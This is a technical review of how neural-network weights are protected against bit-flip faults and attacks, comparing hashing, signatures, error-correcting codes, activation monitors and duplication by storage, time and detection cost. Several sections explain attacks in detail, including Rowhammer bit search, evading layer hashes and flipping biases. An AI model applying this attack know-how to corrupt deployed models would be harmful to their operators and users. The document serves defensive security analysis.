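# Granularity of integrity protection for neural networks, and what it costs

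## Networks, faults and how protection costs are measured

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a deployed network only reads them, so any change outside a planned update is an accident or an attack. Integrity protection means detecting or undoing such changes, and catching errors in the arithmetic itself. A few wrong bits can reduce an image classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, while the program keeps running without an error message.

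The methods differ in protection granularity, the size of the unit that they check, locate or repair. Some compute one short value for a layer of many thousand weights. Others keep two bits for every eight weights, or eight check bits for every 64-bit word of memory. Smaller units take more storage but locate damage more precisely, so there is less to reload or discard when a check fails. Overhead is what protection adds compared with the same network without it. Published overheads are hard to compare, partly because the methods defend against different threats and partly because the overheads are calculated relative to different baselines.

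### Layers, filters and stored bits

Each layer of a neural network takes the previous layer's output values, called activations, and computes new ones. Image networks rely mostly on convolutional layers, whose weights are grouped into filters. A filter might cover 3 × 3 positions across 64 input planes, which makes 576 weights. The layer slides the filter over its input, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the value under it and sums the products. The sums form a new plane called the filter's feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, which are the input planes of the next layer.

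A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) writes a convolutional layer as seven nested loops around this operation. The loops run over the images in a batch, the filters, the input planes, the height and width of the output, and the height and width of the filter, so the number of operations is the product of these seven sizes. For one image, 64 filters of the size above and feature maps of 56 × 56 values, that is about 116 million operations. The layer has only 36,864 weights, but it uses each one at 3,136 positions. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output values, so it uses each weight once per input. Checking the weights by adding them all up takes one addition per weight, which adds very little to the work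 of this convolutional layer but a good deal to that of a fully connected layer processing one input.

The word "kernel" has two meanings in this literature. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021), a defence that hashes layers, uses it for the weights of a convolution. Programmers of graphics processors (GPUs) use it for a program that runs on the GPU in many parallel threads. "Duplicating a kernel" can mean computing one feature map twice or launching a GPU program twice, and these have quite different overheads. Calling the block of weights a filter and only the GPU program a kernel avoids this ambiguity.

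Most of the image networks in this literature store each weight as an 8-bit integer. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, set out the usual scheme. The largest weight in a layer, divided by 127, gives a step size Δ, and rounding turns every weight w into a whole number of steps. Memory holds that number in two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts negatively:

w/Δ = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

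Flipping bit j changes the weight by 2^j steps, which is one step for the lowest bit and 128 for the top bit. In this format, 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. The largest weight in the layer equals 127 steps, so flipping the top bit changes any weight by slightly more than that. A weight near zero, which contributed almost nothing to the output, becomes one of the largest in its layer by magnitude.

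Floating-point weights are more fragile. Some of their bits form an exponent, which scales the number instead of adding to it. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.05 multiplies it by 2^128 and gives about 1.7 × 10^37. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight could stop ResNet-18 from working, so they turned to 8-bit networks, where an attacker has to search for a few flips that do damage. ResNet-18 is an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights and a common test case in these papers.

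### Random errors, chosen flips and attackers on the memory bus

Soft errors are random, transient hardware faults. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, a scheme that hides check bits inside the weights, list reduced supply voltage, ageing and radiation among the causes of bit errors in weight memory. In the usual model, every stored bit flips independently with the same probability, called the bit error rate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MRFI*, a tool that injects faults into a network in simulation, distinguish random errors from permanent faults, which stay in one place. They also distinguish faults in weights from faults in activations. A wrong activation affects the computation for one input, whereas a wrong weight in memory affects every input until something rewrites it. Huang and colleagues also warn that results depend on how the experimenter rounded the weights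 to integers, a setting many earlier tools left unclear.

An attacker chooses which bits to flip, and the best-known way to flip them is Rowhammer. Main memory (DRAM) holds each bit as a small charge. A program that repeatedly opens one row of memory can drain charge from the adjacent rows, which flips bits that the program has no permission to write. Weights are exposed because they take up megabytes to gigabytes and have to be stored in DRAM. On-chip memory (SRAM) uses a different kind of cell, and Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *BARE-AI*, a defence that monitors activations, that Rowhammer cannot affect it. Many defences rely on this difference. They compute a reference signature, a short value derived from the clean weights, before deployment and store it on the chip. At run time, they recompute the signature from the current weights and compare it with the stored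 one.

An attacker using Rowhammer cannot flip arbitrary bits. The attack in *DeepHammer* (2020) starts from a profile of the victim's memory that records which cells flip and whether they flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If no available memory page has a cell at the right offset that flips in the right direction, the attacker has to skip that weight bit and try the next candidate.

Progressive bit search is the standard method of choosing the bits. Rakin and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and a small sample of inputs, 256 images in their ImageNet experiments, but no training data. In each round the search does the following:

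1. It computes, for every bit in every layer, the gradient of the network's error with respect to that bit, which estimates how much a change would hurt.
2. In each layer it flips the bit with the largest gradient, measures the error of the whole network, and restores the bit.
3. It compares the layers, and flips for good the one bit that raised the error most.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. Rakin and colleagues needed a median of 13 bit flips over five trials to reduce the accuracy of 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from about 70% to below 0.2%. For the larger ResNet-50, they needed 11 flips out of 204 million bits. When they flipped 100 random bits of ResNet-18 instead, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

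ResNet-18 holds 93.5 million bits, so the 100 flips behind that last figure amount to a bit error rate of about one in a million, whereas *SANAI* tests the network at rates of up to 25%. The figure therefore doesn't prove that random errors are harmless, but the comparison does show how much the choice of bits matters. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021), which describes a defence that keeps signatures for groups of weights, reports that 913 of 1,000 flips from repeated attacks on ResNet-18 were in the top bit. A low-overhead check on that one bit plane (all the bits in the same position) therefore catches most of the flips this attack makes. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can avoid the top bit but needs more flips.

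Results on random errors may not carry over to attacks, as error-correcting codes show. A code can repair up to t wrong bits in each codeword, which is a block of data plus its check bits. At low error rates, random errors seldom put more than t wrong bits in the same codeword, but an attacker's chosen flips can cluster where the sensitive weights are. In *SANAI*, Rahaman and colleagues used progressive bit search to apply 500 flips to networks whose codewords covered neighbouring weights and could each correct four errors. Between 9 and 49 codewords could not be repaired, depending on the setting. Li and colleagues used only ten flips per attack and found that the targets were mostly scattered, with seldom two in one small group. So the number of flips in a test matters as well as how the attacker chose them.

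Xuan and colleagues consider a stronger attacker, who can watch, alter or replay any data in memory or on the buses. They trust only what is on the accelerator chip. A plain checksum stored beside the data does not stop this attacker, who can compute a matching one for the altered data. An authentication tag, which is a checksum that depends on a secret key, prevents such forgery. But a valid tag does not show that the data are current, because an attacker can put back an old block with its old tag. Designers counter this with version numbers or trees of hashes. Weights that never change leave little to replay, so replay is mainly a problem for activations and other data that the chip writes out and reads back.

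The timing of the check also matters against either kind of attacker. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that authentication at load time does not protect a running model, because the accelerator fetches the weights from memory repeatedly. Their design, *SILK*, authenticates data as they stream into the chip. Li and colleagues similarly object that an attacker can strike between periodic checks.

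### The unit checked, the unit located and the unit repaired

A phrase such as "layer-level protection" does not specify what happens after an alarm. *HASHTAG* checks individual layers, so a mismatch shows which layer has changed, but Javaheripi and Koushanfar prescribe evicting the whole model and reloading it from a clean source. *RADAR* checks, locates and repairs at the level of a group of weights, where "repair" means setting all the group's weights to zero.

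*BARE-AI* detects faults in the model as a whole, locates them by layer and repairs single weights. A classifier first classifies the whole model from statistics of its activations. An index of how far each layer's statistics have drifted then identifies suspect layers. Within those layers, the defence resets weights that lie too far from the layer's clean mean to that mean. The repair is therefore inexact, even though it works on single weights, because it does not recover their original values. This hardly mattered for ResNet-50, where repair after 20 flips raised accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, against 75.3% before the attack. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, repair after 100 flips raised accuracy only from 22% to 27%, against 67.3% before the attack. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the poor result to errors that accumulate through the model's depth and to the loss of the exact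 values.

Exact repair takes more information than an alarm. Two bits can reveal that something in a group of 512 weights has changed. To name the single wrong bit among n data bits, r check bits need a distinct pattern for every position, their own included, and one more for "no error", so that

2^r ≥ n + r + 1.

The smallest solution is r = 7 for n = 64 (eight 8-bit weights) and r = 13 for n = 4,096 (512 weights). Li and colleagues give the same sizes for the Hamming code, the classic code of this type. Their own signature needs only two bits at either group size because it does not locate the wrong bit and fails to detect some changes.

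### Detection rate, false alarms and delay

Detection rate has at least two definitions. Javaheripi and Koushanfar use the share of attack runs in which the defence raises an alarm. Li and colleagues count detected bit flips, and report 9.6 out of 10 for ResNet-18. A defence's rate per model can be higher than its rate per flip. If it caught each of ten flips independently with probability 0.96, it would miss all ten with probability 0.04^10, and so would detect practically every attacked model. Real flips are not independent, since two in one group can cancel in a checksum. The rate per model matters for a defence that only raises an alarm, but the rate per flip is more informative for one that repairs the network, because every missed flip stays in it.

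A false alarm is an alarm on a clean network. A signature computed from the weights changes only if the weights change, so *HASHTAG* has a false alarm rate of zero. A monitor that checks activations can raise false alarms because activations vary with the input. With one random flip in the network, *BARE-AI* had a detection accuracy of 91.3% and a false alarm rate of 4.2%; with eight flips, the figures were 97.4% and 2.9%. If the 4.2% rate held for each check in service, 10,000 checks of an undamaged network would produce about 420 alarms. Because attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms an operator saw would be false.

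Delay before detection is the time between a change to the data and the alarm or, more usefully, the amount of computing that the corrupted data can influence in that time. It depends on how often the defence checks and on the size of the blocks it checks, since a check can finish only when the whole block has arrived. At 4 bytes per clock cycle, a block of 256 bytes takes 64 cycles to arrive and one of 8,192 bytes takes 2,048. An accelerator must either hold the data back that long or compute with data that may be corrupted.

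Qi and colleagues use an intermediate approach with three stages. A small unit that passes its own check waits in a buffer. It may enter the computation once the required further checks have passed, and results may leave the chip only after the system has fully authenticated everything they depend on. An alarm may therefore be many cycles late and still precede the release of a wrong answer, so a delay figure is of little use unless we also know what the system had already released. For *BARE-AI*, Rahaman and colleagues report a decision time of about six cycles, but the monitor works from activations, which exist only after the network has computed with the damaged weights.

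### The storage formula

Storage is the one cost that simple arithmetic predicts well. Suppose that a defence keeps s signature bits for every group of g weights, and that each weight takes b bits. A group occupies g × b bits and its signature adds s, so the relative overhead is

s / (g × b).

The size of the network affects how much storage the signatures take, but not their size relative to the weights. ResNet-18 has 11,689,512 weights of 8 bits each, which makes 22,832 groups of 512, counting the last, incomplete one. At 2 bits per group, the signatures take 45,664 bits, or 5,708 bytes, which is about 0.05% of the storage for the weights. Li and colleagues report 5.6 KB for this configuration, which agrees if a kilobyte has 1,024 bytes. With 2 bits for every 8 weights, the groups are 64 times smaller, so the signatures take 64 times as much storage, about 365 KB or 3.1% of the storage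 for the weights.

The formula also covers error-correcting codes and authentication tags:

| Check | s | g | b | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit signature per 512 weights | 2 | 512 | 8 | 0.05% |
| 2-bit signature per 8 weights | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3.1% |
| 8 check bits per 64-bit word, a common memory code | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 128-bit tag per 8 KiB of 4-bit weights | 128 | 16,384 | 4 | 0.2% |

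The last row uses the tag and segment size from *SILK* and matches the 0.2% that Qi and colleagues report. A long tag over a large block adds a smaller percentage of storage than a two-bit signature over eight weights, yet it makes the weights far harder to change undetected. Reducing the number of bits per weight, b, from 8 to 4 doubles the percentage overhead of the same signature over the same number of weights.

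The formula leaves out whatever a defence stores besides the signatures. *HASHTAG* needs one byte of signature per checked layer but also a 256-byte table for computing the hash, so its total storage can be 257 times the value of s. Some schemes need no extra storage because they write their check bits into the low-order bits of the weights, but this reduces the weights' precision. Qi and colleagues, who use such embedded checks alongside their tags, measured a mean rise in perplexity (a measure of a language model's prediction error) of less than 0.4%. In *SANAI*, Rahaman and colleagues calculate that at most about 48% of a model can have its check bits stored in the low-order bits of the remaining weights.

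### Traffic, time, operations and area

Fetching signatures or tags from outside the chip adds memory traffic, which takes time and energy. Qi and colleagues assume 20.3 picojoules per bit for ordinary DDR memory and 3.97 for HBM2, a stacked memory, so fetching the same tag takes about five times as much energy from DDR as from HBM2. Signatures small enough to fit on the chip avoid this traffic. Protection also adds operations, from one addition per weight for a checksum to a second run of every multiply-accumulate for full duplication. Special checking circuits can take over this work, but they add chip area and power consumption.

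Researchers usually report these overheads as percentages, which mean little without the baseline because the same delay is a smaller percentage of a slower run. Javaheripi and Koushanfar measured 0.7 milliseconds for checking two layers of ResNet-18 on an embedded board. The network took 20.9 seconds per inference on the board's CPU and 198.5 milliseconds on its GPU. The check therefore adds 0.003% when the network runs on the CPU and 0.35% when it runs on the GPU.

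Ranking protection costs by percentage can also put them in the wrong order. In simulations by Li and colleagues, protection with interleaved groups added 60 milliseconds (1.83%) to the running time of ResNet-18 and 3.5 milliseconds (5.27%) to that of ResNet-20, a much smaller network with smaller groups. These figures are for one image at a time. With a batch of images, the processor loads and checks each weight once and uses it for all of them, so the same defence adds a smaller percentage.

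Reported area overheads depend on what each paper counts as the chip. Rahaman and colleagues report 0.41% for the *SANAI* checker on an array of 8 × 8 computing units. *BARE-AI* reports less than 4% relative to Eyeriss, a published accelerator chip, after rescaling it to a newer manufacturing process and to the larger networks. The detection results in *BARE-AI* come from an ensemble of three classifiers running in software, but its area and energy figures are for a much smaller neural network meant to stand in for the ensemble on the chip.

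Some results use another protected design as the baseline instead of an unprotected network. Qi and colleagues report that *SILK* adds 0.41% to the running time of an unprotected network, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design with authentication tags, when the chip reads the weights of a small language model at 4 bytes per cycle. *SILK* also needs 28% more area, but this is relative to the conventional guard circuit, which is only a small part of a chip. Xuan and colleagues report a speed-up of 12.3% and an energy gain of 87.6%, both against earlier protected accelerators, so these figures alone are not enough to work out the overhead of protection.

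## One hash per layer

HASHTAG reduces the weights of a whole layer to a one-byte hash. Javaheripi and Koushanfar presented it in 2021 as the first online detector of weight tampering with provable bounds on its performance. It hashes only the few layers that an attack is most likely to hit, and uses these hashes as reference signatures to check those layers while the network runs. An attack can go undetected if a damaged layer happens to keep its old hash, or if all the damage falls in layers without a hash.

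### The Pearson hash

The hash function dates from 1990, when Peter Pearson published it for text strings. It needs a table T that contains each number from 0 to 255 once, in random order. The computation starts with h₀ = 0 and takes in the layer's 8-bit weights x₁, x₂, …, x_N one at a time:

h_i = T[h_{i−1} ⊕ x_i]

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The last value, h_N, is the layer's hash.

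Changing one weight always changes the hash, no matter how many of its bits change. If only x_m changes, the computations for the original and changed weights reach step m with the same running value h_{m−1}. Combining that value with two different bytes gives two different results. T contains each number only once, so it maps these results to different values of h_m. The remaining weights are identical, so by the same reasoning the running values stay different at every step, up to h_N.

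For example, in a toy version with the numbers 0 to 3, suppose T maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 0, 3 and 1. The weights 1, 3, 2 give the running values 0, 1, 1, so the hash is 1. If the first weight changes from 1 to 3, the running values become 1, 3, 0, and the hash is 0.

### When two changes cancel

With two changed weights, x_m and x_n, the second change can undo the effect of the first. Marking the altered values with a tilde, the hashes agree only if

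h_{n−1} ⊕ x_n = h̃_{n−1} ⊕ x̃_n,

and exactly one of the 256 possible values of x̃_n satisfies this. In the toy version, changing the second weight from 3 to 2 after the first has become 3 brings the running values to 1, 1, 1 and restores the original hash.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar put the chance of such a collision at 1/256, or about 0.4%, for two or more changed weights. For exactly two it is 1/255, since leaving x_n unchanged can't cancel the other change, and with more changes it settles at 1/256. They confirmed the figure by changing between 2 and 16 random bytes in a stream of 1,000 and finding that the collision rate approached 0.004. A plain sum that keeps only its lowest eight bits would do much worse against this attack, because a top-bit flip changes a weight by 128, so any two flips add up to 0 or ±256 and leave the stored sum unchanged.

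If an attacker changes at least two weights in each of l hashed layers, the probability that all l hashes stay unchanged and the attack is missed is (1/256)^l. The probability of detection is therefore 1 − (1/256)^l, which is 99.6% for one layer and more than 99.998% for two. Detection is certain if any hashed layer has exactly one changed weight. Javaheripi and Koushanfar print (1/256)^l as a lower bound on detection, which can't be right, because detection would then become less likely the more layers the attacker damaged.

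The bound is also an average over tables and orderings that the attacker cannot predict, although they call it "worst-case". The user feeds the weights into the hash in a secret order, which can differ from layer to layer. An attacker who knew both the order and the table could damage the network by changing one weight, then calculate the value of a later weight that would restore the hash. Setting that value would take about four bit flips on average. Repeating the hash with a second table and storing both results lowers the chance of an accidental collision to about 1 in 65,000. Only a keyed function, such as the layer-wide authentication tags of later designs, addresses calculated forgery.

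### Choosing the layers by sensitivity

Hashing time grows with the number of layers, so Javaheripi and Koushanfar rank the layers and hash only those at the top. They had observed that most flips made by progressive bit search change the sign of a weight. They therefore define the sensitivity of a weight p as the squared change in the network's loss L (the error that training minimises) when p becomes −p. Measuring this for millions of weights one by one would take too long. But p changes by 2p, and multiplying that by the gradient gives an estimate of the change in loss. After squaring and dropping the constant, the sensitivity is

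S(p) = (p · ∂L/∂p)².

A single backward pass, the computation that supplies gradients during training, gives S for every weight. A layer's score is the average of its five highest values of S. The number five also comes from the attack, which made on average no more than about five flips per run in even the most heavily hit layer. This step requires some labelled data. Javaheripi and Koushanfar set aside 20 images per class, although their introduction says calibration needs no labelled data.

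Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps of size Δ whatever its value, so the flip's effect is better estimated by 128Δ · |∂L/∂p|. Because the formula also depends on the value of p, it gives a weight near zero a score near zero, even when a steep gradient makes that weight an excellent target. The ranking still worked reasonably well on ResNet-20, where layers 1 and 7 had the highest scores and also received the most flips over 50 attacks.

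### Detection on six networks

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six image classifiers that had 8-bit weights. They had trained VGG11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the other four on ImageNet. They ran progressive bit search 50 times on each network, with different random seeds, and stopped each run when accuracy fell below random guessing. With one to five hashed layers, HASHTAG raised an alarm in every run.

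| Network | Layers | Mean flips per attack | Layers hashed | Hashing time | Inference, CPU | Inference, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 0.1 ms | 1.5 s | 110.7 ms |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.1 ms | 0.66 s | 59.4 ms |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 1.3 ms | 7.9 s | 240.7 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0.7 ms | 20.9 s | 198.5 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 1.8 ms | 40.8 s | 229.7 ms |
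| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 0.1 ms | 2.6 s | 182.2 ms |

MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, was the hardest to protect. Hashing three layers caught 96.2% of the attacks, and it took five to catch them all. Three flips are enough to ruin this network, and an attack with so few flips is more likely to miss every hashed layer. If each flip had an independent 50% chance of hitting a hashed layer, one in eight of these attacks would escape detection. An attack with 90 flips, the average for VGG11, would almost never escape.

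The perfect score warrants some caution. The table gives the smallest number of hashed layers that caught every attack, and Javaheripi and Koushanfar found that number from those attacks, without confirming it on fresh runs. Even with fresh runs, 50 detections out of 50 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. When they reduced the number of bits per weight in ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, the defence still caught every attack with more than two hashed layers.

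Requiring only one alarm per attack is also a lenient standard. To cover every flip, for a comparison with the group signatures of Li and colleagues, Javaheripi and Koushanfar had to hash 7 layers of ResNet-18 and 8 of ResNet-20. So some flips were in layers that the two-layer versions didn't hash.

### The cost of hashing some layers or all of them

Each hashed layer needs 257 bytes, including its table, so the five hashed layers of MobileNetV2 need 1,285 bytes. Hashing all 53 layers would need 53 × 257 = 13,621 bytes, which is 0.4% of the network's roughly 3.5 MB of weights, so storage is no reason to leave a layer out. Javaheripi and Koushanfar point out that layers can also share a table, which reduces the total for the whole network to 256 + 53 = 309 bytes.

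Time is a bigger concern. Each step of the hash needs the result of the previous step, so a processor cannot split one layer's hash across parallel units, although it can hash several layers at once. Javaheripi and Koushanfar give times only for selected layers. As a rough estimate, a step takes five clock cycles, or 2.5 nanoseconds on a 2 GHz processor like the one on their test board. Hashing all 11.7 million weights of ResNet-18 on one core would then take about 29 milliseconds, compared with the 0.7 milliseconds they measured for two layers. That is 0.14% of the network's running time on the board's CPU, but 15% on the GPU.

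The difference comes from very slow CPU baselines. ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiply-accumulate operations per image. At 20.9 seconds per image, the CPU completed one operation about every 23 clock cycles, while a processor of this type can complete several per cycle. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023), which presents a defence that plants decoy weights, reports 13.45 milliseconds for ResNet-34 on its own system. Hashing three layers of that network takes 1.8 milliseconds, which is 0.004% of the running time on the CPU in HASHTAG's tests and 0.8% on the GPU, but would be 13% of 13.45 milliseconds. A faster system would also hash faster, but probably not by the same factor, because a chain of table lookups gains little from the parallel hardware that speeds up the network.

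Recovery takes far more work than checking. The byte shows that a layer has changed, but not which of its weights, and the largest layer of ResNet-18 has 2.4 million. Reloading only that layer would mean copying about a fifth of the network. But when most layers have no hash, an alarm in one layer doesn't show whether the others are intact, so the full reload that HASHTAG prescribes is the only safe response. If every layer has a hash, a partial reload becomes reasonable, although any other layer in which the attacker changed two or more weights has a 1 in 256 chance of going undetected. Either way, the network is out of service until the reload finishes, and the fresh copy goes back into memory that the attacker can corrupt again.

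### Attackers who avoid the hashed layers

HASHTAG's threat model assumes the attacker knows a lot, including the hash function and which layers are hashed. But the experiments don't test an attacker who uses this knowledge, because Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the published progressive bit search code unchanged. An attacker could avoid the hashed layers just by leaving them out when the search compares layers in each round. That would still leave 48 of MobileNetV2's 53 layers to attack. No hash would change, so the detection rate would be zero whatever the collision probability.

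Whether such an attack succeeds depends on how many damaging bits the other layers contain. Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 with three different batches of input images, flipping 20 bits each time. Each attack concentrated on a few layers and reduced accuracy to random guessing, but no layer received a flip in all three. This is consistent with HASHTAG's result on the same network, where hashing one layer missed some attacks and hashing two detected them all, but it suggests that the network has several alternative weak spots. Liu and colleagues conclude that checking a few pre-selected layers fails against an attacker who looks for weak spots in other layers.

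Liu and colleagues also measured how many more flips an attacker needs to avoid the protected weights, though for their own defence. *NeuroPots* strengthens the activations of some neurons so that a gradient-based search tends to select the weights attached to them, and it checks those weights. For their strongest test on ResNet-20, they also made other vulnerable neurons less sensitive, and gave the attacker the exact location of everything. The unprotected network failed after 14 flips. An attacker who avoided the decoys needed 82 flips when they made up 1.8% of the weights, and 243 when they made up 2.4%. The extra flips are a serious obstacle under Rowhammer, where every flip needs a suitable memory cell. HASHTAG doesn't make its unhashed layers harder to attack, so avoiding its hashes may take far fewer extra flips.

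A defender can look for alternative weak spots in advance. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), which protects weights by moving them around in memory, runs progressive bit search on a copy of the network until accuracy is near random guessing. It then restores the copy and searches again, skipping the bits already found, for as many rounds as it can protect. HASHTAG could choose its layers this way too, excluding the layers found in each round from later rounds. The number of rounds would give some idea of how much work an informed attacker faces, which a ranking from a single backward pass does not.

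*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) describes B3FA, an attack that chooses which bits to flip without using gradients or input data. B3FA scores each filter by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, divided by the number of weights. In the filter with the highest score, it flips the sign bit of the largest weight, which brings that weight close to zero, and then recalculates the score. The attacker needs only part of the weights, because the method fills in unknown bits so that each weight is as close to zero as possible. With 80% of the weights recovered, 20 flips reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV2 from 69.84% to below 10% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

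Ghavami and colleagues argue that HASHTAG would check the wrong layers, because a large weight can have a small gradient and a small weight can have a large one. They did not test this. They also overlook that HASHTAG's score multiplies the gradient by the weight, so large weights do raise it. They recommend a new ranking based on magnitude, but it would be as specific to their attack as HASHTAG's ranking is to progressive bit search. The owner of a MobileNetV2 could instead hash every layer using 13.6 KB, without having to guess which layers an attacker will target.

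### Flips in the biases

Hashing every layer still leaves a gap if the hashes cover only the 8-bit weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack on the few parameters that quantized networks keep at higher precision. In image networks these are the biases. A bias is a number that the layer adds to every value in a feature map. Networks that use integer arithmetic store it in 32 bits, on the same scale as the sum of products it is added to.

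Flipping bit k of a bias changes that sum by 2^k. For a filter with 576 weights, the sum of products of 8-bit numbers can't exceed 576 × 128 × 128, or about 9.4 million. A flip in any of the top eight bits of the bias changes the sum by at least 2^24, or 16.8 million, which is more than the products can offset. The entire feature map is then at the limit of its range for every input. Abumandour and colleagues compared random flips in different parts of six image networks and found that the squared change in the network's raw output scores was between 65 and 12,000 times larger for a typical bias array than for a typical array of 8-bit weights.

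So the attacker does not have to search for particular bits. CoarseHammer requires knowledge of the network's architecture, but no weights, gradients or input data, and it can use a flip in any bit of the biases. Abumandour and colleagues first assumed that every chosen bit flips, and ran the attack 1,000 times on each of the six image networks. At least 89.8% of the runs reached chance accuracy (the accuracy of always naming the most common class) within 32 flips. On four language models, where the targets were mainly the weights of normalisation layers, at least 81.5% of 200 runs did so within 64 flips. The median successful run needed 14 flips on ResNet-50, the most resistant of the image networks, and only two to four on ResNet-18 and three others. When the researchers instead spread 64 flips over all parameter bits, median accuracy barely changed on five of the six image networks, because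 most of those flips landed in 8-bit weights.

Accepting any bit matters even more in real memory, where few cells flip. Abumandour and colleagues considered a module in which one cell in 100 million is vulnerable and the attacker can examine 1 GiB (262,144 pages). The chance of finding a page with a vulnerable cell at one exact position is 0.26%. The chance of finding a page that can flip some bit of a bias is between 94.8% and practically 100%, depending on the network. In simulations of such memory, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search, *DeepHammer* and B3FA never succeeded. On a real desktop computer with a built-in Rowhammer countermeasure, the median attack using 16 prepared pages reduced all four language models to chance accuracy and ResNet-50 from 96.1% to 21.6%.

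Abumandour and colleagues name HASHTAG among the defences that CoarseHammer gets around, because HASHTAG hashes the layers that a gradient search would attack, but they did not run HASHTAG. How much it would miss depends partly on whether it hashes biases, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar leave unclear. They include biases when they calculate sensitivity, but the hash input they illustrate contains only convolution weights. If HASHTAG does not hash biases, it misses every attack on them.

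If they are, the choice of layers still matters. A ResNet-18 for ten classes has about 4,810 biases. If only two layers with 128 filters each have a hash, the hashes cover 5% of the biases, and four random flips would all miss them about 80% of the time. Even with two of the widest layers, which have 512 filters each, four flips would escape detection about 38% of the time. Hashing the biases of all layers would close this gap with little computation or storage, because the biases take up about 19 KB of an 11 MB network and each layer's hash is one byte regardless of the number of parameters. Alternatively, an accelerator could keep the biases on the chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them.

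CoarseHammer also weakens a fallback argument for HASHTAG. Where there is no secure on-chip memory for the hashes and tables, Javaheripi and Koushanfar consider them safe in ordinary memory because, at less than 5 KB, they are too small for Rowhammer to target. Researchers working on earlier defenses for neural networks had dismissed the biases as targets for the same reason. A stray flip in a stored hash would cause a false alarm rather than hide an attack, but repeated false alarms would force repeated reloads.

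### Activation clipping and checker models

Some defences check the values a network computes and don't require choosing which layers to protect. Abumandour and colleagues tested two of them against CoarseHammer. Ranger, an activation-clipping defence, records the largest value that each activation layer produces on a sample of the training data, and cuts off anything above it at run time. Ranger left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six image networks. Integer networks already clip each layer's output to the 8-bit range, and in 91% of the activation layers Ranger's limits were identical to the ends of that range, so a corrupted feature map stuck at the limit is within bounds. Abumandour and colleagues then tried stricter limits, set separately for each feature map and applied after every operation. The attack still succeeded in 96.8% to 100% of runs on five networks, and in 66.5%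 on ResNet-50, down from 89.8%.

*DeepDyve* (2020) introduced a checker model, a small network trained to imitate the main one. If the two disagree on an input, the main network processes it again. Abumandour and colleagues used a checker half the size of the main network. Even before the attack, its false alarm rate was 9%, which is high compared with a hash, which raises none. Because the checker's biases are stored in the same kind of memory, they flipped 20 bits in each network. More than 96% of inputs then triggered an alarm, which makes the attack hard to overlook. But running the main network again did not improve the answers, because the flipped biases were still in memory.

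## Duplicating kernels, layers and feature maps

Running a network twice and comparing the outputs avoids the false alarms that a smaller checker model raises. The same weights and input give the same output, so a difference means that something went wrong in one of the runs. With three runs, a majority vote can also pick the right answer. Two runs need about 100% more arithmetic than one, and three need about 200% more. Some manufacturers accept this overhead. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) points to Tesla's driving computer, which has two fully redundant chips.

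Repeating a computation catches errors that the hash of a layer can't. The hash covers the stored weights, but a particle strike or a drop in voltage can corrupt a sum inside the processor while every weight in memory is correct. Most research on repetition deals with these soft errors and assumes that error-correcting codes (ECC) already protect the memory. The goal is to repeat only the GPU kernels, layers or feature maps in which an error is likely to change the answer.

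### GPU kernels and layers

In *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018) studied two programs that find pedestrians in street scenes. The first, which does not use a neural network, has five GPU kernels that compute histograms of brightness gradients and pass them to a conventional classifier in the last kernel. The second is YOLO, a convolutional network with 32 layers. They injected random faults into each kernel or layer and defined its vulnerability factor as the fraction of faults that changed the program's output. They classed an output error as having a major impact if the program missed a pedestrian or if more than 10% of its detections were false.

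When the researchers overwrote random variables in the histogram program, 15.6% of the faults in the kernel that normalises the histograms had a major impact, compared with only 0.39% in the kernel that computes them. So they didn't duplicate the computing kernel, which takes 48% of the running time. They duplicated the normalising and classifying kernels, which together take 37%. In the kernel that resizes the image, they duplicated only a few variables for colour correction.

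With ECC memory, repeating the calculations was enough and added 11.8% to the running time. Without ECC, protection also required duplicating and checking the values in memory, which raised the overhead to 84.8%. Duplicating the whole program would have added about 150%, so assuming that the memory was safe saved at least as much time as choosing which kernels to duplicate. In a further round of fault injection, both versions detected more than 80% of the errors with a major impact.

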